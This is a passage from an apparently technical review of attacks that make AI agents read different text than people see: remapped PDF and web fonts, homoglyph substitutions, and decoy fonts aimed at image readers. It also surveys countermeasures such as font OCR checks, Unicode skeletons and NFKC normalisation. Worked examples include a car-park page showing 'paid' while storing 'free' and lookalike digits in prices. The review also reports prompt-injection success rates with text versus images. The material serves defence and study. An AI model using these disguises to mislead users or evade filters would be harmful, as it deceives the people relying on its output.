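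In some products, the service, rather than the model, may determine whether the model reads extracted text or looks at the page. In Liu and Ming's tests, only the longest PDFs misled Gemini's web chat. This fits the prediction about long documents, but the service probably switched to extracted text by a fixed rule. A model that receives only the extracted text can't look at the page, even if it detects signs of manipulation.

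To test the explanation, researchers could give an agent a rendering tool and several versions of one contract, including an unaltered version, a decoy and a fully scrambled version. They would run each version many times and record the agent's answers and whether it used the tool. The unaltered contract would provide a baseline for how often the agent renders a file. If plausible text stops the agent from checking how a file looks, the agent should render the decoy about as rarely as the unaltered contract and the scrambled version much more often.

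Two partly scrambled versions of the document would show whether gibberish makes an agent suspicious or only keeps it from finding the answer. One would scramble the name of the state in the governing-law clause, so the agent could see that the answer was missing. The other would scramble "successors and assigns", so the document would still seem to answer the question without those words. A suspicious agent would render both versions, while an agent that was only trying to finish the task would render the first and might answer "no" for the second.

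Researchers could also add a contradiction to the decoy. Suppose the governing-law clause had "Delaware" in its underlying text and a later clause, in an ordinary font, mentioned "the Maryland law that governs this agreement". If the agent then rendered the page, that would show that an inconsistency in readable text is enough to prompt a check. Repeating the experiment with contracts of different lengths would test the prediction about long documents. Researchers could also tell the agent to check how the page looks. If it then answered "Maryland", that would show it was already able to find the right answer.

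Browser agents that receive both DOM text and a screenshot are a different case, because they already have an image of the rendered page. LayerX excluded agents that render pages from its test, and Tritium used documents instead of web pages. Such an agent would probably notice the difference on LayerX's page, since the text would be mostly fan fiction and a green message would dominate the screenshot.

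The car-park page would be a harder test because only one word differs. Researchers could ask an agent about Sunday parking after giving it only the page's text, only a screenshot, or both. If it answered "paid" from the screenshot alone but "free" when it had both, it could read the visible word but relied on the stored text.

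## Homoglyphs: studies of people and of language models

A page that uses homoglyphs still stores the word that people see, but with a letter or two from another alphabet. Homoglyphs therefore can't make a driver read "paid" while a text-reading agent reads "free", the way a remapped font can. The agent's language model may understand the altered word or misread it. Even if the model understands it, a simpler program around the model, such as a search tool or a filter, may look for an exact match and find nothing.

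### One word in two alphabets

Unicode keeps Latin and Cyrillic lookalikes separate partly because merging them would break conversion between capitals and lowercase. Latin H and Cyrillic Н look the same, but their lowercase forms are h and н. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) point out that lookalikes also occur within English, where a lowercase l and a capital I are nearly identical in some fonts, and "rn" can pass for "m".

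Suppose the car-park page stores "paid" with a Cyrillic а and the Cyrillic і used in Ukrainian. The sign looks the same. UTF-8, the usual way of turning code points into bytes on the web, uses one byte for each basic Latin letter and two for each of these Cyrillic letters, so the word now takes six bytes instead of four.

**"Paid" in ordinary letters and with two lookalikes**

| Visible letter | Ordinary code point | Ordinary bytes | Code point in altered word | Bytes in altered word |
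|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | U+0070 | 70 | U+0070 | 70 |
| a | U+0061 | 61 | U+0430 | D0 B0 |
| i | U+0069 | 69 | U+0456 | D1 96 |
| d | U+0064 | 64 | U+0064 | 64 |

An exact search for "paid" looks for the bytes 70 61 69 64. On the altered page it finds 70 and then D0, so the match fails at the second byte.

Language models have a different difficulty because a program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, before the model receives it. Most tokenizers build their list of pieces from sequences that occur often in a large body of text, and "paid" is common enough that it will usually be a single token. Words that mix alphabets are so rare that the list is unlikely to contain a piece with letters from both. The altered word would therefore split into at least three tokens, p, аі and d, or more if the list has no аі. The exact split varies between models.

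Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, found that replacing 10% of the characters in a sample passage with lookalikes changed the tokenisation 70% of the time, because one altered letter can break up a whole word.

Security researchers have discussed lookalike letters since at least 2002, when Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, in *The Homograph Attack*, described how they had legally registered a copy of Microsoft's web address with a few Russian letters in it. They compare the problem to the older one of typing the letter O for a zero in a printed listing, which programmers used to guard against by crossing their zeros. Most browsers now expose many mixed-alphabet web addresses by displaying them in a coded form, but they do nothing similar for the text of a page.

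### What people notice

Many fonts draw the Latin a and the Cyrillic а with the same outline, so the two letters produce the same pixels and readers cannot tell them apart. According to *Bad Characters*, however, a type designer can choose to make even characters that a writing system treats as identical in form look different. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that Unicode publishes one list of characters that should share a shape and another of characters that people tend to confuse.

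A site's own font may also reveal the lookalike. If the font contains only Latin letters, the browser has to take the Cyrillic а from another font, and that letter may look heavier or wider than its neighbours.

*ShamFinder* (2019) describes an experiment on how much two characters must differ for people to tell them apart. The researchers drew characters from GNU Unifont, a free font that covers much of Unicode, as black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted the pixels in which two characters differed, then showed pairs to crowd workers, who rated them from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). Pairs that differed in four pixels averaged 3.57, on the confusing side of the scale, and pairs that differed in five averaged 2.57, on the distinct side. The exact threshold is uncertain because the experiment used only 20 pairs at each distance, with about five usable ratings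 per pair.

The workers in this experiment saw both letters side by side and knew to compare them. Someone reading a parking sign sees only the lookalike а in "paid" and is thinking about parking, so the ratings probably overstate how often people would notice a lookalike on a page. The researchers used a single font and acknowledge that another might produce different pairs. No published study seems to compare how well people spot the same lookalikes in different fonts.

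In *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, Tran, Sawaya and colleagues (2019) tested a much larger group, 2,067 people, and also found that how well people recognised lookalikes varied with visual similarity. But their participants judged web addresses, where people have more reason to look for a fake than they do in a paragraph.

People can also notice that a character is odd and still read it correctly. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses visibly altered Chinese characters. Some are split into their components, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Others have components replaced with similar symbols from another script, so that 加 becomes the Japanese カロ. Two people who saw the altered forms without any context named the original character in 99.13% of 1,144 answers. The score is high partly because the researchers had discarded forms that they couldn't easily read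 themselves. All the answers were correct for forms with symbols from other scripts, but the published percentages imply that these made up only about 30 of the 572 forms.

### How lookalikes broke earlier software

In 2021, Boucher and colleagues asked Google Translate to translate "paypal" into Russian, and it correctly gave the company's name. When they replaced one Latin a with a Cyrillic а, which looks the same, it mistranslated the word as "папа", Russian for "father".

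Boucher and colleagues then tested five open models and three commercial services. The tasks included translating English into French, detecting abusive comments and judging whether one sentence contradicted another. A program altered up to five places in each sentence, using lookalikes, invisible characters, or characters that reverse the reading order or delete their neighbours. It tried different positions and kept the most damaging version.

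Lookalikes, reversals and deletions each reduced the performance of IBM's detector by up to 75% on 250 abusive comments. In another test, the researchers tried to make a model give a chosen verdict on pairs of sentences, and the best technique succeeded in 80% of cases with five changes. With no changes, the success rate would have been about a third, because one of the three possible verdicts was already correct.

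These are worst-case figures, because the program could make more than 300 attempts per sentence to find well-placed changes. Lookalikes scattered over a web page by someone who can't test them on the model would probably do less damage.

*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) reports that a single non-Latin lookalike in an image generator's prompt could make the picture reflect cultural biases. A person reading the prompt would see nothing unusual.

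Lookalike characters can also make detectors of AI-written text unreliable. Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors on five collections of text, each with 1,000 passages by people and 1,000 by language models. They measured accuracy as a correlation, where 1 means every verdict is right and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The average was 0.64 on the original texts. It fell to 0.17 when they replaced a random 5% of characters with lookalikes, and to −0.01 when they replaced every character that had a lookalike.

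Several of the detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the ones before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

Language models tend to choose likely words, so a low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text. Five tokens that each have a probability of 0.5 have a perplexity of 2. If a lookalike character splits one of them into three tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, the perplexity rises to about 11, and the passage looks more like human writing. Creo and Pudasaini attribute the rise both to the larger number of tokens and to their lower probabilities. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so extra tokens raise it only if they are improbable.

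Replacing characters with lookalikes doesn't always make a text pass as human-written. Five of the detectors labelled nearly everything human after the replacement, but DetectGPT and Ghostbuster labelled nearly everything AI-generated once enough characters had been replaced.

The more recent *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found a smaller effect. A detector built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, caught every AI-written sample in the original text, 87% with lookalikes in 5% of positions, and 59% with lookalikes in 20%. Raising the share to 30% made no further difference. Two of the detectors in *SilverSpeak* also use RoBERTa, and one of them had a correlation of zero in every collection at the 5% level. The measures differ, because a detection rate counts only the AI-written samples, but detectors with the same underlying model evidently don't all fail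 at the same share of lookalikes.

A language model can assign very low probability to the tokens of "paid" and still work out what the word means, so none of this shows whether a chatbot would understand the altered passages.

### What current models understand

Part of the difference between older and newer models comes from how their tokenizers handle rare characters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Style Attack Disguise*, explain that the tokenizer of DistilBERT, a small older model, replaces unrecognised characters with a single marker for unknown text. The model can't recover the original character from this marker. RoBERTa's tokenizer and those of many large language models instead break the character into smaller pieces. Zhang and colleagues regard the extra pieces as interference. But the pieces still identify the character, so a model trained on enough mixed-script text can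 learn that a Cyrillic а between p and i stands for an a.

The behaviour of recent chatbots supports this. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. They began by putting lookalikes into a standard mathematics question, which ChatGPT and Gemini answered without difficulty. The models could even answer a version that people found hard to read because nearly every character had been changed.

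Some of this success came from memory. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from the phrase "nonzero rational number", the models silently put it back, because the question appears in well-known textbooks. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model read the altered characters, since it may have filled in the word that usually goes there.

That distinction matters in the car park example because "Sunday parking:" could be followed by "free" or "paid". If only the a and i in "paid" are Cyrillic, the Latin p and d rule out "free". If all four letters were lookalikes, a model relying only on context could guess either word.

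Lookalike digits caused more trouble. In a textbook puzzle about an 8-gallon jug of water, Alexander and colleagues replaced the 8 with a lookalike of 6. People would read it as a six, but Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. In a question about the product of 7x and y, ChatGPT ignored a lookalike 7 and wrote about x and y. In a series of fractions, it read four copies of a lookalike 7 as π and solved the problem consistently with that reading. When there was only one copy, it said that some symbols hadn't displayed correctly, assumed the number was 1 and solved the wrong problem.

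The researchers then fooled ChatGPT and Gemini on all 69 questions in their main test. The average question took 1.54 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.67 with Gemini, and the hardest took 12. But they could keep changing a question until the model failed, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence of how often a single lookalike works. They also chose lookalikes that the models had failed to identify when asked. Those are likely to be obscure symbols, while the Cyrillic а is an everyday letter. Digits may not be much harder than letters when both have familiar lookalikes.

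There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The number of altered characters ranged from zero to ten, so a model seems to have failed at least one question that contained no lookalikes. Rewording may have caused some of the other failures too, since Alexander and colleagues report no results for the reworded questions in ordinary characters. They don't name the model versions, and they judged for themselves whether people could read the symbols.

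The examples still suggest that lookalikes in prices are a risk. Someone who can't read one letter of a word can usually work it out from the rest, but the rest of "£90" doesn't reveal the 9. An agent that found an unfamiliar lookalike in a price might say it couldn't read the price, drop the digit, or guess. A guess would be the worst result for the user, because it would look like any other price.

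*Style Attack Disguise* is about letters that people can easily see are unusual, such as circled letters, letters in coloured squares and Unicode's bold mathematical alphabets. MacWright, who found Cyrillic lookalikes in the social mode of Sans AI, says that people on LinkedIn use such characters to fake bold and italic type. Zhang and colleagues used these letters to change how models classified the emotion or attitude in short texts. Styling a few words worked 88% to 99% of the time against three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B).

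These rates also come from repeated tries. The method began with one styled word and added more until the verdict changed, up to a limit of 25 queries. A verdict can change because the model misread a word or because the text was a borderline case.

Styling every word worked less well on these models than the gradual method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy styling leads a model to look for the original text. The comparison is uneven because the fully styled version had only one try. Their explanation still has some support, because the fully styled version also had only one try against DistilBERT and RoBERTa but did better than the gradual method.

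The three language models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots. Zhang and colleagues also tested commercial translation services. When every word was styled, Google, Alibaba and Baidu lost 86% to 96% of their score on a standard measure of translation quality. We can infer little from these results about the effect of a familiar lookalike in the middle of an ordinary word.

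Wang and colleagues tested twelve stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models sorted Chinese posts into four categories, such as hostile or harmless, before and after the researchers altered some characters. Over 176,916 paired tests, accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points. The share of harmful posts the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of harmless or unclear posts they flagged rose by 4.7 points.

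The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text, but their scores fell by just five points. If a model was right about 60% of the original posts, losing a quarter of those decisions would lower its score by about 15 points, so it would have to gain about 10 points on posts it had first got wrong. Many of the changed decisions were therefore probably borderline. The human annotators often disagreed about the categories too, with an agreement score of 0.333, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

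Altering the words that mattered most for the decision did more harm than altering the words around them, as one would expect if the models sometimes failed to read the altered words. When the models received the posts as text, they had particular difficulty with symbols from other scripts, which people read without trouble. Wang and colleagues asked the models to write down what they saw, interpret the message and then give a verdict, and found errors at all three stages.

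These studies suggest indirectly that a current chatbot will understand a word such as "paid" with one or two common lookalikes. Alexander and colleagues showed robustness on famous questions, and Wang and colleagues found modest losses with much more visible changes in a different language. Misreading is still a real risk with obscure symbols, single digits and short labels that have little context. A better test would use sentences in which two opposite words fit equally well, such as the one on the parking sign, and compare the model's answers with and without lookalikes over many runs.

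### When an exact match fails

A model's ability to understand a word doesn't help if another program has already failed to find it. An assistant may use a search engine to choose which pages to read, and a filter may discard some of them before the model sees any text. A comparison site might look for the same product name in two shops. If these programs compare characters exactly, one Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one is enough to prevent a match.

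Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, tested search engines with altered copies of Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English. For Google and Bing, they published 100 randomly chosen articles in eight versions, including an unaltered one and one with every possible character replaced by a lookalike. When they searched the altered pages for each title in ordinary letters, neither search engine reliably found the lookalike version. When they typed the title in the same lookalikes, Google usually returned the altered article. Bing did so less consistently, and it had indexed fewer of the pages.

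The researchers repeated the test on Elasticsearch, open-source software that many organisations use to search their own documents. They could load all 224,219 articles themselves without waiting for a company to index them. Elasticsearch also treated words spelled with lookalike characters as different from the originals. One version used lookalikes picked by hand to keep the text looking normal, so the result doesn't depend on strange-looking letters.

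Someone could use this gap to spread false information. The researchers imagine a seller who promotes an unproven drug on social media and writes its name with lookalike characters. A person who copies the name into a search engine finds only the seller's sites, because no others spell it that way, while a person who types the name finds the ordinary results.

The effect on a normal search was milder. The researchers put between one and nine lookalike characters into each of 100 questions and searched the whole web. The results differed more from the original ones as the number of lookalikes grew, but the search engine could still use the remaining ordinary words.

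They also gave the article titles to Bing's chatbot, which used GPT-4, and to Google's Bard. When they replaced every letter, the chatbots almost always cited different sources than for the ordinary title, and their answers were worded differently too. The model may have misread the title, or it may have understood it and passed the altered characters to a search engine that found nothing useful. A title with every letter replaced and no surrounding text is also much harder to interpret than a sentence with one altered word.

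These results are more than three years old, and the companies may have changed their search engines since. No experiment is needed to show that a program that still compares exact characters will fail to match a homoglyph to the original character, because the bytes differ. Newer language models are less likely to prevent this outcome than the other two, because the comparison happens outside the model.

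The failure can also be hard to see in an agent's answer, because a model that interprets the altered "paid" correctly will probably write the word in ordinary letters when it replies. But if the agent copies the word from the page into a search box, it copies the Cyrillic letters too. A filter that collects every car park marked "paid" would leave this one out, and a model that received only the filtered list could not detect the omission.

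### Why a screenshot hides the difference

If a font draws the Latin a and the Cyrillic а with the same outline, swapping one for the other doesn't change the page's image. An agent that reads screenshots therefore can't tell which letter the page stores, even by zooming in. It reads "paid", as the driver does, and forms the same beliefs about the price and the spelling.

OCR usually restores the Latin letters. The Eclectic Light Company reports that Live Text, Apple's tool for reading text in images, did an excellent job on a lightly disguised passage and on a more heavily disguised version that included typewriter-style letters and Roman numerals.

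Recognition gets harder when the lookalike has a visibly different shape. In *Bad Characters*, the OCR program misread lookalikes more often than ordinary letters, even though it had been trained on the font in the images. A model that reads the altered Chinese characters from an image also has to interpret unfamiliar shapes. A person would notice that something is odd in such cases, and the agent may too.

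An agent that reads a page from a screenshot gets the right word but not the underlying characters it would need for an exact match. Suppose it sees "paid" in a screenshot of a long page of parking rules and uses the browser's find function to locate the passage. It types four Latin letters, but the word on the page contains two Cyrillic letters, so an exact search finds nothing. The agent could then wrongly conclude that the page never mentions paid parking, despite having seen the word.

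## Tests of countermeasures: reading the screen, checking the font, normalising characters

Three main methods can help an agent read "Sunday parking: paid" as the driver does. The agent can look at an image of the page, a program can check whether the page's fonts draw the right letters, or the software can convert lookalike characters to ordinary ones before the model receives the text.

### Reading the page as an image

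Liu and Ming think the strongest defence against PDFs with misleading text is to read the rendered page, as long as a service does this for every document. In Tritium's contract tests, some models read the rendered page without being prompted, but mainly when the text was gibberish.

The remedy depends on how well models read letters from images. Nguyen, Tran and Huynh (2026), in *Legibility vs. Extractability*, tested this at Auckland University of Technology because they wanted to stop students from giving chatbots screenshots of restricted material. They designed three fonts with increasingly distorted letters, some with strokes borrowed from Chinese and Japanese, and asked four chatbots to copy out text from images. They also tried three effects on Arial text: shifting colours, moving lines, and a "cloud blur" that keeps only the area around the mouse cursor sharp.

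**Approximate share of characters each chatbot read correctly**

| Text style | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Claude | Gemini | Ease of reading for people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Font 1, mildly distorted | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Font 2, more distorted | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Font 3, heavily distorted | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2 |
| Arial, shifting colours | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
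| Arial, moving lines | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| Arial, cloud blur | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that custom fonts leave modern OCR largely unaffected. Their figures support this for DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini with the two milder fonts, but ChatGPT read a fifth of the characters or fewer. They also say that all the tools stayed near 90% with moving lines, although their table shows about zero for ChatGPT. They don't report model versions or the number of samples, and they presented the work in July 2025, so the scores are a rough guide to older products.

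The Arial row matters most for remapped fonts, which usually draw ordinary letter shapes. All four chatbots read Arial almost perfectly, so they should read "paid" in a screenshot of the car-park page as easily as in one of a page whose visible and underlying text match.

The blur defeated all four because a single screenshot has only one sharp patch. Nguyen and colleagues expect it to keep working because OCR can't follow a cursor, but a browser agent can move the mouse and take a screenshot at each position. The blur also doesn't change the stored characters, so an agent that reads the underlying text would still get all of it unless the site protected it another way.

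Reading from an image can also cause errors in tasks where every character matters. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) took the text that an agent's tools returned and drew it as black letters on a white background. Three models' scores on customer-service tasks then fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On 100 programming tasks, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. An edit to a program has to match the existing code exactly, so one misread character can make the edit fail. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain part of either drop. Zhang and colleagues warn that such errors can produce confident wrong answers. A model could, for example, misread a digit in a parking charge and confidently report the wrong amount.

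Their method would not help with the car-park page. It draws the text after the software has extracted it, so the agent would receive a clear picture of the word "free". To catch a remapped font, the image has to come from the original page with the site's font loaded.

Zhang and colleagues designed the method, which gives a model images instead of text, to weaken prompt injections. When they gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image, the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image. They then tested the best attacks that automated programs and human testers could find. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 97.6% of test cases with text and 9.5% with images. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, images reduced the rate only from 100% to 97.8%. Agents that operate a screen may not get the same benefit. After the researchers trained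 three models to follow harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

An agent could also compare the screenshot with the DOM text and report any difference, but this is slow and produces false alarms. Rendering and OCR took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per academic PDF, while scanning the file's structure took less than 0.3 seconds. DAISY's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* explains that page markers and different paragraph breaks would have filled a character-by-character comparison of two versions of a document with irrelevant differences. The project therefore compared only paragraphs of at least 100 characters, a rule that would have skipped the parking sign. It also found faults in the PDF's own text layer, so a real mismatch doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

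### Fonts aimed at image readers

Some designers have tried to make text that people can read on a screen but AI models can't. Mixfont's *Decoy Font*, released in July 2026, draws two letters in the same space, with a thin, sharp outline of a decoy letter over a blurred shape of the real one. The outline stands out up close, but from farther away it fades and the blurred letter becomes readable. The idea comes from hybrid images, such as a picture that looks like Albert Einstein up close and Marilyn Monroe from a distance.

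Mixfont gave images of Decoy Font to ChatGPT and Gemini 3.5, and neither read the real message. Gemini answered "BINGE SHOWS". The stored text is correct, and people can copy it into a text editor. An agent that reads the text therefore gets the real message and one that reads a screenshot gets the decoy, which is the reverse of what happens on the car-park page. A driver holding a phone might also read the decoy, since Mixfont tells anyone who can't see the real message to move away from the screen or squint.

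The online version of Decoy Font lets a writer choose both messages, but the downloadable font probably offers less control. If it relies only on its cmap, each letter always has the same decoy, and the outlines will usually spell nonsense. Shrinking or blurring the screenshot would be a simple countermeasure, since it should remove the thin outlines just as stepping back does. Mixfont acknowledges that an agent that can write code may get past the decoy, and that prompting an agent to look for hidden letters can help.

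Ghost Font, which Mixfont released the same month, makes short videos in which moving dots form the letters. These dots look exactly like the ones in the background, so no single frame shows the message. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro analysed an example for 19 minutes and reported a message that didn't exist. Claude Fable and GPT Sol 5.6 Ultra found only the decoy message, and both struggled until Mixfont told them what technique to look for. But Mixfont says Ghost Font is also "pretty hard for humans to read", and the prototype accepts only 36 characters, so it isn't practical for displaying an article.

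These are the maker's own demonstrations, without success rates, and newer models may do better. Such defences can become outdated. The designer Sang Mun covered the letters of ZXX, a typeface from 2013, with noise and false marks to defeat OCR. When Mixfont gave a sample to ChatGPT 5.5 in its Instant mode, the model read the words from one image on the first attempt.

### Checking only the characters a document uses

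OCR on a whole document repeats a lot of work, because the same letters appear thousands of times. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood and colleagues proposed checking each font instead. Their program lists the character codes that the document uses in each font, draws each one once, runs OCR on the drawings and compares each result with the character that the code normally represents. If the code for e produces a shape that OCR reads as d, the program has detected a deceptive font. The same researchers' patent application, *Content masking attacks against information-based services* (Liu, Lu and colleagues), describes the same steps.

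By their estimate, the OCR program has to read 100 to 2,000 characters instead of the 50,000 to 75,000 in the whole document, which reduces its work by a factor of 25 to 750. Skipping unused characters also saves work, because an embedded font can contain as many as 65,536.

Reading fewer characters also reduces false alarms. An OCR program that reads 99.9% of characters correctly would still misread 50 to 75 in the whole document, and each error would look like tampering. In a set of 100 to 2,000 characters, it would misread about two at most.

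OCR may misread a correctly drawn character, for example reading the Icelandic letter þ as p, and the program would then report a mismatch. Markwood and colleagues therefore run OCR on fonts in advance and list the characters it confuses. For a listed character, the program accepts the ordinary letter as a match. This makes the check more tolerant of accented and foreign letters, but a Cyrillic а that looks like a Latin a will also pass. The check is right to pass the font here, because the font draws the Cyrillic letter correctly.

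Markwood and colleagues compared their method with OCR on whole documents in three experiments. In the first, they varied the share of disguised characters from 5% to 20% across ten PDFs. In the second, they disguised 30% of the characters in another ten PDFs and varied the length from one to ten pages. In the third, a timing test, they used 20 PDFs of up to 20 pages. They report that their method was more accurate than OCR and needed less computation.

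All three experiments used files with many disguised characters, whereas a contract might have only one altered word. In principle, the method should handle that case well, because it checks a character that appears once as thoroughly as one that appears a thousand times. The researchers' own fully disguised papers would also be easy for it to handle, because almost every drawing would be wrong.

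### Tritium's alphabet test

Tritium wanted to keep the fonts embedded in legal documents because replacing them can move page breaks. In 2026 it published a check that draws a fixed set of 80 characters in each font, whether or not the document uses them. The set is "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" in lowercase and in capitals, without the spaces, followed by the ten digits.

The program runs OCR on the drawing and counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the result into the expected text. This number is called the Levenshtein or edit distance. The score is

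accuracy = 1 − (edit distance / number of characters)

A font that displays every character correctly should score exactly 1, and Tritium treats anything lower as a possible sign of deception. A font that shows the stored 1 as a 2 but displays the other 79 characters correctly scores 0.9875. In Tritium's tests, Google's Noto font passed the check and a version of Noroboto that swaps M and D failed.

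Two fonts are too few to show how often the check raises false alarms, and requiring a perfect score could produce many. If OCR read each character correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, about 8% of legitimate fonts would still fail. Missing letters may be an even more common problem, because publishers often remove unused letters from a font to make the file smaller. If a font lacks a z, the program can't draw one properly, and the font fails even if it is legitimate. Markwood and colleagues' method avoids this because it draws only the characters in the document.

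Tritium's fixed set also misses some disguises. It contains no punctuation, so a font could draw a stored full stop as a comma and change "1.500" into "1,500" on screen. It also contains no private codes, so a version of Noroboto that scrambles text with private codes but draws ordinary letters correctly would score 1. Markwood and colleagues' program would draw the private codes, recognise the shapes as ordinary letters and find that the letters don't match the codes.

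Either check would probably have flagged the font on LayerX's page, which drew ordinary English as gibberish. Both would also catch each font in the Maryland contract that draws at least one Latin letter as another, if OCR reads the letter correctly.

### Honest letters with dishonest rules

Neither check would catch a font that uses a substitution rule to show "free" as "paid". Markwood and colleagues' program draws f, r and e separately. Tritium's also draws one character at a time, without a shaping engine, the software that applies substitution rules. All the letters would pass, and the agent would still tell its user that parking is free.

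Tritium suggests that a finished version of its check might use a shaping engine. That change alone would not help, because "free" doesn't appear in the 80 test characters, so the rule would never run. A better check would draw each distinct word on the page once, with the substitution rules switched on. It would catch the car-park font and most of the words that ShieldFont replaces. But a rule can also depend on neighbouring text, such as one that replaces "free" only after "parking:". To catch that, the program would have to draw whole lines, which is almost the same as reading the page.

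The problem mainly affects web pages, where the browser applies the font's substitution rules each time it displays the text. A PDF normally stores the glyphs that remain after substitution. Its text would contain one code that displays "paid" and a table that maps that code to "free" for extraction software. A check that compared the displayed word with the extracted text could catch this.

A program could also check a font's substitution rules by drawing the output of each rule, running OCR on it and comparing the result with the letters that the rule replaces. A rule that joins f and i would pass because the output still reads as "fi", but a rule that draws "free" as "paid" would fail. This takes longer for fonts with thousands of rules, but the program only has to check each font once.

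### Icon fonts and other honest mismatches

A check on substitution rules would also flag many harmless fonts. Google's Material Icons font draws a house where the page stores the word "home", and a cross where it stores "close". Programmers' fonts often draw "!=" as a single ≠ sign, and barcode fonts turn digits into bars. The designers of these fonts intended the drawing to differ from the stored characters, but not to mislead anyone.

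A program could sort out most of them by checking whether OCR reads a different letter or no letter at all. A disguise works on people only if the wrong word is legible, so a font that draws a clear d for a stored e is suspicious, unlike one that draws a house or a set of bars. This test is imperfect, since the icon for "close" looks like an x and some company logos are single letters. Decorative fonts are a bigger problem. ChatGPT misread most of the characters in Nguyen and colleagues' mildest font, and a checker with similar weaknesses could wrongly flag a legitimate font.

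In Liu and Ming's tests, the false-alarm rate depended on the type of document. Their scanner looks for structures that could make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible text, such as incomplete information about which characters a font contains. They ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, all of which they treated as harmless. The font rules flagged 0.24% of the web PDFs but 6.81% of the papers. A conference that rejected every file flagged by these rules would reject about one harmless paper in fifteen. The rules for replaced text, which would catch an altered ToUnicode table, flagged 0.46% of the web PDFs and 0.02% of the papers.

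The scanner also found all 25 tricks in Liu and Ming's collection. This is weak evidence that it would find others, because they wrote its rules to detect those tricks.

Attackers could also adapt their glyphs to the checker, so that OCR reads the stored letter but people read a different one. Such glyphs would pass every test described here. Decoy Font wasn't built for this purpose, but it shows that people and models can read the same shape differently. Liu's *Creating Content Verification Tools to Protect Document Integrity* describes a project by one of the *PDF Mirage* researchers to build defences against glyphs adapted in this way with machine learning, but gives no results.

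### Normalising lookalike characters

Homoglyph text needs a different remedy because the font displays each character correctly. Many programs already normalise text, converting different encodings of a character to one standard form. NFKC, one of Unicode's standard forms, replaces characters that Unicode defines as variants of others. A circled ⓐ, a full-width ａ and a mathematical bold 𝐚 all become an ordinary a.

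NFKC leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged because Unicode defines it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. If a page stores "paid" with a Cyrillic а and і, an exact search for the word still fails after NFKC. NFKC also doesn't convert letters in solid coloured squares, such as 🅰, which people can easily read.

Unicode Technical Standard 39, which deals with security, defines a method for detecting lookalikes by reducing text to a "skeleton". A program first separates accents from their letters and removes invisible characters. It then uses a published table to replace each remaining character with the standard representative of its group of lookalikes. Finally, it separates any accents the replacements introduced. Under the standard, two pieces of text are confusable if they have the same skeleton.

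**Effects of the two methods**

| Stored text | After NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| "paid" in Latin letters | paid | paid |
| "paid" with a Cyrillic а and і | Still contains both Cyrillic letters | paid |
| "paid" in mathematical bold | paid | paid |
| £10 | £10 | £lO |
| ৪, the Bengali digit four | ৪ | 8 |

The skeleton of £10 contains a lowercase l and a capital O because the table replaces those digits with letters they resemble. It also replaces m with "rn". Under the standard, skeletons are therefore only for comparison and should not be shown to users or stored in place of the text. A search program could compare the skeleton of the query with the skeletons of words on the page, find the altered "paid" and show the original passage.

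Even comparing skeletons can cause errors in other languages. The Russian word сор means litter, and its skeleton is the English word "cop". A search engine that relied only on skeletons would mix Russian pages about litter with English pages about the police. The damage would be worse if software gave an agent the skeletons instead of the original text. Most Russian words would mix alphabets, and a Bengali price of four taka would appear to be eight.

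NFKC causes fewer problems with foreign alphabets but can change the meaning of numbers. It turns 10² into 102. It also splits ½ into a 1, a fraction slash and a 2, so 1½ becomes 11⁄2.

A more selective program could convert lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets. It would correct a Latin "paid" containing two Cyrillic letters and leave the Russian сор alone. However, someone could avoid the mix by writing all of "paid" in Cyrillic lookalikes, using an old Komi letter for the d. The program would then have to detect that a Cyrillic word makes no sense in an English sentence. Some legitimate text also mixes alphabets. NFKC can itself introduce a mix by changing the micro sign in "µm" to the Greek letter mu, so a program that checked for mixed alphabets afterwards would wrongly flag the symbol for micrometre.

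Normalisation probably helps search tools and filters more than it helps current language models, which can usually understand a word with one or two common lookalikes. It could help a model read an unfamiliar digit if that digit is in the table. It does not help against a remapped font, because the stored "free" already consists of ordinary Latin letters.

### Which remedy works against which disguise

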